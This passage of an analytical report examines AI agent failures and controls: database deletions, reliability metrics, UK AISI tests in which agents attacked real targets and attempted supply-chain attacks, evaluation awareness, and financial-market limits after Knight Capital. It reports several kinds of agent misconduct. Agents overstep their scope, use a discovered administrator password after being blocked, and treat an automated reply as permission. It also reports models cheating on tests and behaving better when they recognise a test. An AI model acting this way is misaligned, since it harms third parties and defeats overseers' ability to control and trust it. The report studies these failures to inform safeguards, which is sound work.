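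Kaya and colleagues describe another case, from February 2026, in which an agent at DataTalks.Club ran a command that deleted a live database on Amazon's cloud, together with its automatic snapshots. Amazon's support staff restored the database a day later from an internal copy. More recently, Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* described an agent that had access to a production server and wiped a finished season.

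The argument for blaming the system is that the same request from a tired programmer or a faulty script would have done the same damage. If so, we would expect people to cause such losses too, and the losses to stop where the design improves, even if agents keep making mistakes. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund’s infra* (2024) describes how a mistake by Google Cloud nearly wiped out all the data a $124 billion fund kept there. Copies in other regions did not help, but the fund was saved by a backup with another company.

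In June, after the April repair, a Railway customer reported deleting a live project from the command line while clearing out empty ones (whoszsubham, 2026, *Accidentally deleted production project + Postgres*). Railway replied that command-line deletions were immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard. This seems to contradict Abdelwahab's statement that all deletions now waited 48 hours. The April change may have covered only volumes, not whole projects, but the exchange leaves this unclear.

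The offsite backups have limits too. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, another customer, docrocket-mad, asked for the same recovery as PocketOS after a command run inside the database destroyed its contents. The accepted answer on Railway's forum was that the company's safeguards covered deleted volumes, not commands run inside an otherwise working database.

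Kaya and colleagues tested both the model and the system by setting small, openly available models to work on nine database systems that held the records of an invented shop. Most tasks contained an unannounced hazard, such as a request to free disk space that an agent could meet by deleting something important. With default settings, the share of trials in which agents permanently destroyed protected records ranged from 3.0% to 16.8% across models and from 0% to 15.5% across databases.

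Apache Cassandra was the only database with no permanent losses. Agents destroyed protected records there in 62 of 432 trials, but Cassandra automatically takes a snapshot before anyone empties or deletes a table. The researchers recovered everything, though they did so within seconds of each mistake, which is a best case. Across all nine systems, more than half of the permanent losses affected only a backup copy stored beside the live data. Agents deleted that copy because it was not on a list of things to keep, or because deleting it was an easy way to free space.

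One result closely resembles what happened at PocketOS. The researchers restricted the agents' permissions and left an administrator's password in one of the tables. Agents encountered the password in 106 trials and used it in 24, nearly always after the database had rejected one of their commands. In 18 of the 24, the agent used it to finish a change the user had requested. The researchers made this count after seeing their data and tested no commercial agent. Still, it shows that using a stronger credential when blocked is not unique to Cursor or Claude.

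The model therefore strongly affects how often an agent attempts something destructive, but the system around it largely determines whether the damage is permanent. PocketOS could not have audited Claude for this failure, but it could have checked what its token allowed and where its backups were. Agents will probably make similar attempts again, and companies that keep their only backups where an agent can delete them will sometimes lose data permanently.

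### What the incident counts measure

The largest count of such cases comes from Cyera, a data security company. In *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, Halamish and Tokarev (2026) collected 7,246 public records from incident databases, research, the press and online discussions, covering September 2023 to May 2026. They used Claude to clean and sort the records, then reviewed the results by hand. They found 344 verified cases of harm relevant to companies, 188 of them without an outside attacker.

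The count shows that these accidents happen repeatedly, including 65 cases of deleted data or code, but its details are less reliable. The three main categories add up to 218 cases, which matches neither total, and the article does not explain why. The article defines the 188 in one place as cases without an attacker and in another as cases that involved live company systems. It also still said that PocketOS had permanently lost data a month after Railway's statement. Cyera has a commercial interest as well, since it presented *The Helpful Agent Problem Part III* (2026) as part of a series on the problem that its new product, Agent Guardian, addresses.

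Even a complete count of failures would not give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many tasks agents carried out. If they carried out 10 million tasks on live systems over the period, 188 failures would be about one in 53,000, but if they carried out 10 billion, it would be one in 53 million. The true number of failures is also unknown, and Halamish and Tokarev believe that companies keep many of them quiet. They found only 27 cases from January to November 2025, then a sharp rise from December, which they link to the spread of coding agents. Wider use could have raised the number of cases even if each agent had become safer.

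The surveys come from vendors, which may have a commercial interest in the results. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), published in the trade publication LeadDev, reports a survey by Undo, a company that sells debugging tools. Undo questioned 300 senior engineering leaders at large American and British companies in July and August 2026, and 81% said their organisation had had an incident or outage linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months. In an earlier survey of 500 American respondents by another vendor, Qodo, 89% reported ever having had an AI-related incident.

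These figures are mostly about faulty code that AI tools helped to write, not agents acting directly on live systems. They count organisations rather than failures, so a company with one incident counts the same as a company with fifty. By the formula for at least one failure in N runs, 81% would fit a failure rate of about one in 600 changes if every company had released 1,000 AI-assisted changes in those six months, or one in 60,000 if every company had released 100,000. Large companies had outages before AI coding tools existed, and neither survey result comes with a comparison group that did not use the tools.

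In tests by Kaya and colleagues, agents with default settings caused permanent loss in 392 of 3,887 trials, or about one in ten. But eight of the twelve tasks contained a deliberate hazard, and the models were far smaller than those companies usually pay for, so the result doesn't measure how often commercial agents fail at ordinary work.

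## How often agents misbehave when the same task is run many times

Testers can measure an agent's failure rate by giving it the same task many times from the same starting point and counting the runs that go wrong. A count of incidents does not give this rate.

Most published scores come from benchmarks, standard sets of tasks that an agent usually attempts only once each, and show the share of tasks it completed. If an agent scores 90% because it has a 90% chance of success on every run, and the runs are independent, its chance of succeeding ten times in a row is 0.9^10, or about 35%. Another agent with the same score might always succeed on nine tasks out of ten and always fail on the tenth. A company can avoid giving the second agent the tasks it fails, but the first agent can fail on any task. For example, it might give a customer a refund on Monday and refuse the same refund on Tuesday.

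### Fifteen models, five runs per task

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) sets out to measure this difference in fifteen models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The researchers used two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require a general assistant to browse the web, handle files and reason in several steps. τ-bench simulates customer service, and the researchers used 26 airline tasks in which the agent talks to a customer and changes bookings or pays refunds. Each model attempted every task five times, for 955 runs per model. The researchers then repeated the tasks with reworded instructions, with changed data formats, and with tools that failed at random 20% of the time.

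They took four aspects of reliability from aviation, nuclear power and car-making, and defined twelve measures, each running from 0 to 1:

- Consistency is whether repeated runs of a task turn out alike, in their result, the actions taken and the resources used.
- Robustness is how well the agent keeps up its success rate when conditions change. An agent that drops from 80% to 60% scores 0.75.
- Predictability is whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results.
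- Safety combines how often the agent breaks a rule with how serious the breach is.

The consistency score for a task's results is (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the share of its five runs that succeeded. Five successes score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, because the formula measures consistency, not success.

The main predictability score is 1 minus the average squared difference between the agent's confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 for success and 0 for failure. An agent that always reports 90% confidence and succeeds 90% of the time scores 0.91, even though its confidence doesn't help identify the 10% of tasks it failed. The researchers therefore also measured discrimination, which is whether confidence is higher on successes than on failures.

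The safety score is 1 minus the product of the frequency of violations and their average severity, and the worst violations have a severity of 1. An agent that commits one of the worst violations in a hundred runs, and no others, therefore scores 0.99. The researchers left safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging it with the other measures would hide such rare disasters.

Over 24 months of releases, the models became much more accurate but only slightly more reliable. Reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on GAIA. Every model's results were inconsistent from run to run, and small models were often as consistent as large ones or more so, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to attempt a task. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action each time but in a different order, so the action log of one good run is an imperfect guide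 to the next. They handled broken tools well, but rewording the request could change whether they succeeded.

Recent models judged their own chances of success more accurately on average than earlier ones, and they broke far fewer rules. On the airline tasks, the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund, and serious violations were rare. But discrimination, meaning how well a model's confidence separates its successes from its failures, did not improve noticeably on GAIA, and some of the newest models were worse at it than their predecessors.

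Five runs are too few to reveal rare failures, because an agent that fails a task 10% of the time still has a 59% chance of passing all five and scoring a perfect 1. The researchers also turned off random sampling in the models that allowed it, so the remaining variation came from sources such as rounding differences and server load. Agents run with ordinary settings may be less consistent.

Earlier researchers had found errors, such as wrong answer keys, in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. When they compared the two sets, almost all the agents' predictability and safety scores were better on the 26 tasks than on the full 50. An auditor using the full set would have blamed the agents for some failures caused by errors in the tasks. Rabanser and colleagues also miscalculated consistency in an early version of their paper, so figures quoted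 from that version may be out of date.

Software teams call a test that fails intermittently "flaky". *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) describes the same problem in agents and notes that there is no accepted standard for how much testing is enough. It cites a survey of open-source agent projects in which most of the testing effort went into checking whether the agent did its job, and only 7–8% of tests covered matters such as security, privacy or performance.

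A company can accept more inconsistency from an agent when a person checks its work. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time may be a useful assistant to a programmer who reviews its code, but is unacceptable as an autonomous system if its failures are unpredictable.

### Two tests by the UK AI Security Institute

An agent can also do something harmful that nobody asked for. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured this in two sets of hacking tests in 2026.

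The first measurement was unplanned. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute was comparing two simulated computer networks by having seven models try to break into them, in 122 runs. On 28 July, its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test machine. They stopped all the runs within an hour, then searched the records with automated tools and expert reviewers. In 10 runs, agents had taken a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and deceive the person responsible for approving it.

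Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. The other five models took none in 44 runs combined. That is weak evidence in their favour, because they averaged only about nine runs each, and a model that misbehaves on a quarter of its runs has about an 8% chance of nine clean ones.

AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block help with hacking. According to OpenAI, the instructions named the networks the agents could attack but did not specify how the agents could use the internet. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that it could not succeed without going beyond its task. In others, the agent went beyond its task even though it had everything it needed to complete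 it.

For the second measurement, AISI tested GPT-6 Astra in a simulation before the model's release, again with the cyber classifiers off, and published the results on 28 September. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed an unrequested supply-chain attack, one that reaches its target through software the target relies on, in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% and the older GPT-5.5 in none.

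Those percentages do not reveal the number of runs. If Astra and Sol had equally many, the smallest number that fits both figures is 48 each, with 14 completed attacks by Astra and 3 by Sol. A 95% interval is the range of failure rates that fit a result reasonably well, and the standard formula known as Wilson's gives these intervals if the runs are independent:

| Test | Model | Bad runs / all runs | Rate | 95% interval |
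|---|---|---|---|---|
| July, live internet | All seven models | 10 / 122 | 8% | 5% to 14% |
| July, live internet | Mythos 5 | 9 / 43 | 21% | 11% to 35% |
| July, live internet | GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 / 35 | 3% | 0.5% to 15% |
| September, simulation | GPT-6 Astra | 14 / 48 (inferred) | 29.2% | 18% to 43% |
| September, simulation | GPT-5.6 Sol | 3 / 48 (inferred) | 6.3% | 2% to 17% |

Under these assumptions, the gap between Astra and Sol is too large to be due to chance. More runs would make the simulation's intervals even narrower.

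The July intervals are probably too narrow because the runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and instructions online for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. AISI traces most of the 19 actions to one agent's sustained line of activity, so counting them as 19 separate failures would be misleading.

The September rates may also be too low. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (AISI, 2026) says that some runs used up their budget early in an attack, and that longer runs might have produced more complete attacks. GPT-5.5 also had fewer test cases than the other two models, so its result of zero is less informative.

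Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the older models never did. An automatic reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A company that relies on an agent to ask first therefore needs a person to answer those requests. AISI then changed the instructions to restrict the agent explicitly to a list of local systems, but Astra still occasionally completed an attack.

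### What the rates mean for ordinary use

Neither test measures how often a customer's agent would attack somebody. Customers normally get these models with the filters on, and few ask an agent to break into a hardened network. The software developer Simon Willison called the July attacks "entirely unsurprising" given the open internet access and disabled filters. AISI accepts that its own choices partly enabled the behaviour and does not claim to know how likely it is elsewhere.

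That criticism explains why the agents could do harm, but not why they went beyond their task. All seven models had the same open internet access, and AISI caught only two of them misusing it, one of them in a single run. In the later simulation, stating the scope clearly did not entirely stop the behaviour. So the tests do provide evidence about the models, although only for a narrow kind of work.

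A model can also look better than its predecessor in one test and worse in another. OpenAI reported that Astra was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions in realistic browsing and office environments. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* cites a simulation of 54,218 tasks in which Astra was flagged for serious misbehaviour 34 times and Sol 73 times, or about once per 1,600 tasks for Astra and once per 740 for Sol. In AISI's simulation, however, Astra's rate was more than four times Sol's.

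Both results can be right, since reliability depends on the setting. Someone choosing between the two models for office work would learn more from OpenAI's figures, provided the office resembles the simulation. In that simulation, Astra had fewer flags overall but more for searching for credentials, the behaviour that led to the deletion at PocketOS. In one case it extracted a service credential and used it to read Slack messages.

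At a rate of one serious flag per 1,600 tasks, an agent that carries out 100,000 tasks a day would still be flagged about 63 times a day, though outside checks might stop many of the flagged actions from doing damage. In AISI's July incident, a human maintainer rejected the malicious code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting harm but acknowledged that in several cases the outcome had depended on people's vigilance, with no technical barrier to stop a more capable agent.

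### When the model recognises the test

More runs narrow the 95% interval around the estimated misbehaviour rate, but if a model behaves better when it recognises that it is being tested, the estimate will be too low even after thousands of runs.

In September 2025 Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, and OpenAI reported that a model's awareness of being tested had grown during an experimental training run. The share of cases in which its written reasoning included the possibility that it was in a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. They also found evidence that such awareness made the models they studied less likely to misbehave covertly.

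The size of the error depends on how often the model recognises the test. Take the worst case, a model that behaves perfectly whenever it does. If it recognises a share a of the tests and misbehaves at rate r in the rest, then

measured rate = (1 − a) × r.

Suppose the tests give a rate of 5%. If a, the share of cases the model recognises as tests, is 20.6%, the rate among unrecognised cases is only slightly higher, at 6.3%. If a is 90%, that rate is 50%. The 20.6% counts only awareness that the model wrote down, so the true share could be higher. Models also leave other important things out of their written reasoning. AISI found in July 2026 that every model it had checked for cheating in tests attempted it, often without discussing it in their reasoning.

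It is hard to make a test environment look real to an agent that can explore it. In April 2026 AISI reported a test of OpenClaw, the agent that the unauthorised Cline release installed, in a closed environment. Despite AISI's initial precautions, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of the human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research.

Awareness of the simulation can also raise the measured rate, because a model that thinks nothing is real may do things it would not do to a real company. AISI calls this awareness the main limitation of its September result, so Astra's 29.2% could be too high or too low. The July incident is similarly ambiguous, because AISI cannot say when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

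But a model that mistakenly believes it is in a test can still cause real harm. Anthropic has described four incidents in which Claude reached real systems during hacking evaluations. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet.

### Where repetition is cheap and where it is not

Despite these problems, software agents are easier to test repeatedly than many other technologies. A tester can restore an agent's surroundings to the same state and run it again, on a hundred machines at once, without endangering anybody. If the agent misbehaves in several percent of runs, a modest number of runs will almost certainly reveal it. The tester can then change one instruction or permission and measure whether the rate falls, as AISI did with its statement of scope.

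Even long tasks can be affordable. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports on a later AISI test, in which agents attacked a simulated company network. The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra, a newer model, took 15.4 hours and cost $168. At that price, finding at least one failure would cost roughly this much:

| Failure rate | Runs for a 95% chance of at least one failure | Cost at $168 a run |
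|---|---|---|
| 29.2% (Astra, simulated attacks) | 9 | $1,500 |
| 6.3% (Sol, simulated attacks) | 47 | $7,900 |
| 1 in 1,600 | 4,800 | $800,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | $50 million |

A large developer can afford the runs in the first three rows. Short tasks cost far less than $168, so a company whose agent answers simple requests could also afford those in the last row. AISI has also released a free tool, optstop, that keeps testing where results are uncertain and stops where they are precise enough.

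Someone still has to find the failures among all those runs. Anthropic did this when it searched for incidents like its four known ones. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed them. The review found the four incidents again and no others as severe. This is some evidence that the method works, but four incidents are a small test, and Anthropic used its own model as the reviewer.

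Claude's failure rate should be measured against the number of runs in which it had a hacking task and an open connection that it believed did not exist. That number may be small. All four incidents came from evaluations that one partner built with the same kind of misconfiguration. Most of the other transcripts probably gave Claude no comparable opportunity, so dividing four by the full 9.2 million would be misleading.

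A tester who knows about such a situation can recreate it and run it a thousand times. Much of AISI's success in September came from knowing what to look for, and the institute considers information from earlier incidents a valuable source of such tests. To find failures that no earlier model has shown, a tester must first think of the situation, and AISI describes finding these failures as an urgent and open technical question.

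## Knight Capital, 2012, and the limits placed on trading software since

Testers can find only the failures they think to look for, so financial regulators also rely on limits that work whatever the cause of an error. Programs have sent orders to stock markets without human sign-off for decades, and brokers must cap what those programs can do. On 1 August 2012 the caps at Knight Capital, an American broker, failed, and its software turned 212 small customer orders into more than four million trades in about 45 minutes. The firm lost over $460 million.

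Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) detailed the failure in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement that Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

### How one server out of eight caused the loss

The program at fault, SMARS, was a router. It took a customer's order (the parent) and sent smaller orders (its children) to exchanges until they had filled the parent. It still contained an old function, Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. The failure then built up in four steps:

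1. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that told Power Peg when a parent order was full. Nobody retested Power Peg, which would now send child orders without end if anything switched it on.
2. For a New York Stock Exchange programme due to open on 1 August 2012, Knight wrote new code to replace Power Peg. The new code reused the flag, a yes-or-no marker, that had once switched Power Peg on.
3. From 27 July Knight installed the new code in stages. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and no second person checked.
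4. On 1 August orders carrying the flag arrived. Seven servers handled them correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg.

From 8:01 that morning, an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

After the market opened, technicians looked for the cause while SMARS kept trading. They guessed that the new code was to blame and removed it from the seven good servers, which then began to malfunction like the eighth. Littlewood and Strigini's warning that the harm from a bad fix has no upper limit applies here.

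Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and owing about $3.15 billion of shares it had sold but did not own. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight's trades made up over half the volume, so some other investors got worse prices than they otherwise would have, and some got better ones.

### A failure that investigators could fully explain

SMARS contained no AI model, and investigators could fully reconstruct its failure, which they traced to one server, one flag and one edit made seven years earlier. Knight is a useful baseline for AI agents because the firm lost $460 million even though an auditor could have read the software line by line.

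The new code was correct, so testing it would not have revealed the fault, which was that one of the eight servers did not have it. Installing the code in stages did not reveal the fault either, because orders that used the flag did not arrive until 1 August. Test orders sent through the live servers might have revealed it. If the servers shared orders evenly, 23 test orders would have had a 95% chance of reaching the bad server at least once. Having a second technician compare the eight servers would have been simpler, and the SEC thought this check could have prevented the event.

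An AI agent could cause the same loss without leaving a faulty line of code for anyone to find. The Mills Review, a 2026 study of AI in retail finance for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), says that models may answer similar questions differently, which makes it difficult to reconstruct what happened and why, according to a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman. An investigator could rerun an agent on the market data that preceded a loss and find that it trades sensibly.

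The explanation at Knight came too late to prevent any of the losses. A cap on the firm's total position would have prevented nearly all of them, even if nobody had ever discovered the cause.

### Limits that work without understanding the program

The SEC had adopted such a requirement, Rule 15c3-5 or the "market access rule", in November 2010, and it applied to Knight from 2011. A broker with direct access to an exchange must have controls that block orders in three situations:

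- The order would take a customer, or the whole firm, over a credit or capital threshold set in advance.
- Its price or size is outside set limits, judged order by order or over a short period.
- It looks like a duplicate.

The broker must also review its controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify them every year. Knight paid $12 million to settle the charges. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under the rule.

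A check of this kind uses the order, the account and the running totals, but not the reason for the order, so it works the same way whether the order comes from a person, SMARS or an AI agent. In this report's terms, it is a hard limit if the program cannot change it.

Knight had several limits, but none of them stopped the unwanted orders. Most of its checks for wrong orders came before SMARS, so they examined the 212 valid parent orders but not the millions of child orders. One check capped the price of each order at 9.5% from the market, but it did not apply to orders that arrived before the opening, as these 212 had. Knight had also set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but had not connected it to any system that could stop an order. Senior staff could see the position growing on a monitoring screen, but the screen did not display the limits or raise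 an alarm, and it lagged when trading was heavy.

A check on the size of each order would not have helped either. Knight's four million trades covered 397 million shares, an ordinary size of about 100 shares each. Comparing the number of shares leaving SMARS with the number entering it would have exposed the problem almost at once.

The effect of a working cap is easy to estimate. If a firm's positions cannot exceed L, and prices move against it by a fraction m before it can sell, then

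loss on the positions ≤ L × m.

Knight lost about 7% of the value of its $6.65 billion in unwanted positions. If a cap had held those positions to $2 million, the same percentage loss would have been about $140,000. At that morning's average pace, SMARS would have reached the cap in about a second. The cap must also count unfilled orders, or the firm can exceed it when they are filled. Knight's position limits did not count them.

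The formula covers only one set of positions at a time, so an agent that repeatedly buys and sells the same $1 million of shares can lose a little on each round all day without coming near the cap. A loss limit addresses this by shutting down a strategy once it has lost a set amount. Knight had automatic limits of this kind, but only for certain strategies in one trading group.

The EU's 2017 regulation on algorithmic trading adds a requirement that firms test an algorithm before releasing or substantially updating it. They must show, among other things, that it does not behave in an unintended manner. Testing can support that claim for common failures but not for rare ones, as the 3/n rule implies. It is also unclear what counts as a substantial update when a supplier changes the model behind an agent. Another of the regulation's requirements suits agents better. Before release, firms must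 limit how many instruments and venues the algorithm can trade on, and how large its orders and positions can be.

The same regulation requires a kill switch that lets the firm immediately cancel all its unexecuted orders. Knight had no procedure for halting SMARS. Even a perfect switch leaves the firm with whatever it has already bought, and a person or an automatic trigger has to activate it. At Knight, each minute of delay cost about $10 million on average.

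Exchanges have circuit breakers, which halt trading for everyone. In the US, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 index normally halts the whole market for 15 minutes, and a 20% fall closes it for the day. A separate mechanism pauses individual stocks that move too far too fast. Knight's trades pushed some shares up and others down, and the index never came close to a 7% fall.

| Limit | Agent failure it would stop | Agent failure it would miss |
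|---|---|---|
| Price and size check on each order | An order for a million shares instead of a thousand | Millions of unwanted orders for 100 shares |
| Duplicate check | A loop that resends one order | Repeated orders that vary in size or stock |
| Firm-wide cap on positions | A runaway position, whatever its cause | Repeated small losses below the cap |
| Loss limit | A losing strategy that keeps trading | Improper trades that make money |
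| Testing before release | Failures that are common in the test | Rare failures, later changes and different behaviour in real use |
| Kill switch | Further orders after someone notices | Damage done before that, and positions already held |
| Market-wide circuit breaker | A crash that many agents feed at once | Harm to one firm or its customers |

None of these controls reliably catches orders that are improper but within limits. Suppose an agent reads a confidential email about a takeover, buys 200 shares at a normal price, and makes money. The same order would be legal if the agent had read only the newspaper. Rule 15c3-5 requires controls designed to ensure compliance with all regulatory requirements, but the legality of this order depends on what the agent knew, which the order doesn't show. In experiments, AI agents have traded on inside information, colluded and herded.

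An agent can also harm a customer through legal orders. Carolan and colleagues at the law firm Reed Smith point out that a broker paid per transaction has a reason to encourage customers to use an AI agent that trades around the clock. No single trade would break a limit, but the fees could use up the customer's savings.

### What authorities asked for in 2026

Financial firms already use agents, though mostly not to trade on their own. A survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, described in The Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), found that 80% of the 105 firms that answered in full had deployed agents, mainly to support decisions that people made and carried out. The figure does not cover the whole sector.

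In June the Financial Stability Board (FSB, 2026), which brings together financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions, published a draft of twelve "sound practices" for firms that adopt AI. They are voluntary, and the FSB stressed that it did not intend them as an international standard. According to TechCentral (2026), the FSB called for limits on what agents can do and human approval for high-risk actions, such as transactions above a certain size. It also suggested that firms adapt their personnel controls and treat agents as "synthetic employees".

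The FSB dropped that suggestion from the final version, published on 15 October. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that the final text instead warns that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret goals in unexpected ways. This is an improvement, because a manager can often infer from an employee's good record in one job how they will do in a similar one, but that inference is much weaker for an AI model.

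The final version also asks firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval. InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026) adds that the intensity of oversight should depend partly on how explainable the system is, and that firms should consider compensating controls where they cannot choose a more explainable one. In effect, the FSB accepts that firms will use some systems they cannot fully explain. It also recognises that approval can go out of date. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes a warning that an agent's capabilities can change when it gets new tools or prompts.

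A trigger based on transaction size has the same weakness as a check on each order. If payments above $10,000 need approval, an agent can make twenty payments of $9,000 without it. The agent may do this without intending to evade the rule, because a larger payment was blocked and smaller ones went through. The firm can close this gap by also applying the threshold to the daily total.

Human approval also takes time, and Knight's SMARS completed about 1,500 trades a second. In a speech on 30 June, *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, argued that requiring a person to approve every action by an agent was unlikely to be realistic. She said that trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly. Her most immediate concern was the growing hacking ability of AI agents, but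 she also saw a risk that many trading agents would respond to the same trigger in the same way and make a market shock worse.

Breeden raised the possibility of guardrails like circuit breakers or kill switches to limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. The Bank is working with the Bundesbank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements on simulations of how an agent's design affects herding. She suggested that such work could explore whether markets need the switches, but she did not propose introducing them. A news report carried by Euronext listed them among measures "under consideration", which is slightly stronger than what she said.

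It is unclear what a special switch for AI would add to existing circuit breakers, which respond to price falls whatever the cause. It could stop agents while letting people keep trading, if exchanges knew which orders came from agents. Using it before prices had fallen far would require someone to recognise faulty AI behaviour quickly, and Knight's staff could not find the fault in their own conventional software in 45 minutes.

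The FCA has so far relied on existing rules. In October it published examples of good and poor practice from its work with firms. The National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026) reports that some firms had no formal process for testing and approving uses of AI, which left gaps in the records an auditor would need. According to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026), the FCA also said that firms' incident reports must cover significant AI failures and near-misses. Near-miss reports would reveal failures that a limit happened to catch, which public incident counts rarely include.

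Guidance specifically on agents followed on 24 November. Infosecurity Magazine quotes the FCA as expecting firms to show that they understand the systems they use, including "the controls necessary to manage those risks in real time and in stress situations". The firm and its senior managers remain responsible even if another company supplied the agent. The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms* adds that firms should work out how to tell when they are dealing with a customer's agent, what the customer has allowed it to do, and who is liable if they accept its payment instructions.

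A firm cannot show that it understands an AI model the way a programmer could have understood SMARS. But the FCA's list includes the agent's degree of autonomy, risks and controls, and a firm can document and test much of that from the outside. The guidance does not specify how much evidence is enough.

US banks have less guidance. Federal banking regulators issue model risk guidance on how banks should check the models they rely on, but the April 2026 version, SR 26-2, leaves out generative and agentic AI and refers banks to their broader risk management, according to Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*. Mike Hsu, who formerly led one of those regulators, and his colleagues argue that the exclusion has left a vacuum in what supervisors expect, and they are proposing a scheme to fill it. Brokers must still follow Rule 15c3-5, which covers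 their orders whatever program produces them, but that rule does not cover an agent that pays a bank's suppliers or closes fraud alerts.

### Agent reliability profiles

The scheme that Hsu and colleagues circulated in September 2026 would give each deployed agent a standard document, a reliability profile. The profile makes a limited claim that a test can disprove: the agent works reliably within a stated boundary. They write the boundary as

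S = (T, O, A⁺, A⁻, C).

T is the agent's autonomy, on a scale from T0, where it only makes suggestions, to T4, where it acts without approval and software blocks anything outside its limits. O is the setting it works in, such as card payments for retail customers. A⁺ and A⁻ are the kinds of action it may and may not take. The scheme sorts actions into twelve classes, from reading data to moving money and creating other agents. C is the set of controls around the agent.

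The profile covers a particular deployment, so the same model with different tools or access tokens needs a new profile. It lists the changes that cancel it, such as removing a critical control or updating the model in a way that could alter tested behaviour. If several agents work together, the profile has to cover them jointly, because one might retrieve data, another prepare a payment and a third submit it, even though no single agent could do all three.

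Firms can support the claim at three levels. At Level 1, the firm compiles its own documents and settings but runs no tests. At Level 2, it tests the agent in its own environment, and at Level 3, an independent assessor runs the tests. Each part of the boundary gets its own level, and the profile's overall level is the lowest of them. An agent with independently tested autonomy, setting and actions but untested controls would rate only Level 1.

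One test checks whether reviewers examine the agent's proposals, since people tend to start approving without looking after a long run of correct ones. The scheme would occasionally show reviewers a wrong proposal, with the action blocked to prevent harm, and measure how many they catch. If the records suggest that reviewers approve almost everything by reflex, the agent moves to a higher autonomy tier, regardless of the firm's policy.

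Knight's history suggests that a Level 1 profile could be misleading. In 2011 Knight's staff listed the firm's controls, confirmed that they worked as intended and concluded that Knight complied with Rule 15c3-5. They did not consider what would happen if SMARS itself malfunctioned. In March 2012 the chief executive signed a certificate that he believed confirmed compliance. Level 1 reviewers comparing documents with settings might have noticed that nothing enforced the $2 million limit, but only if someone had listed that limit as a control. A Level 2 test that deliberately made the router malfunction would have been much more likely to expose the gap.

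Even at the higher levels, a test that finds no failures cannot rule out rare ones. The scheme requires repeated runs, with more where mistakes would do more harm, but the number is set in each test plan. It handles the remaining risk better by also testing the controls, such as caps on payments.

The profiles remain a proposal. The September draft includes worked examples for a coding agent and an agent that sorts financial-crime alerts. Its abstract lists a design, a testing method and a plan for introducing the scheme in stages, but no trial results. Hsu and colleagues consider all three levels feasible with current methods. They also want a shared test environment where supervisors could compare agents from different banks, which they acknowledge needs more technical work, starting with defining what such a test should cover.

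## AI trading agents in experiments: insider dealing, collusion and herding

Caps on orders and positions do little to stop an agent from trading on inside information, and even less to limit the combined effect of many agents that each stay within their caps. Most of the evidence on these problems comes from simulated markets.

### What trading agents do in 2026

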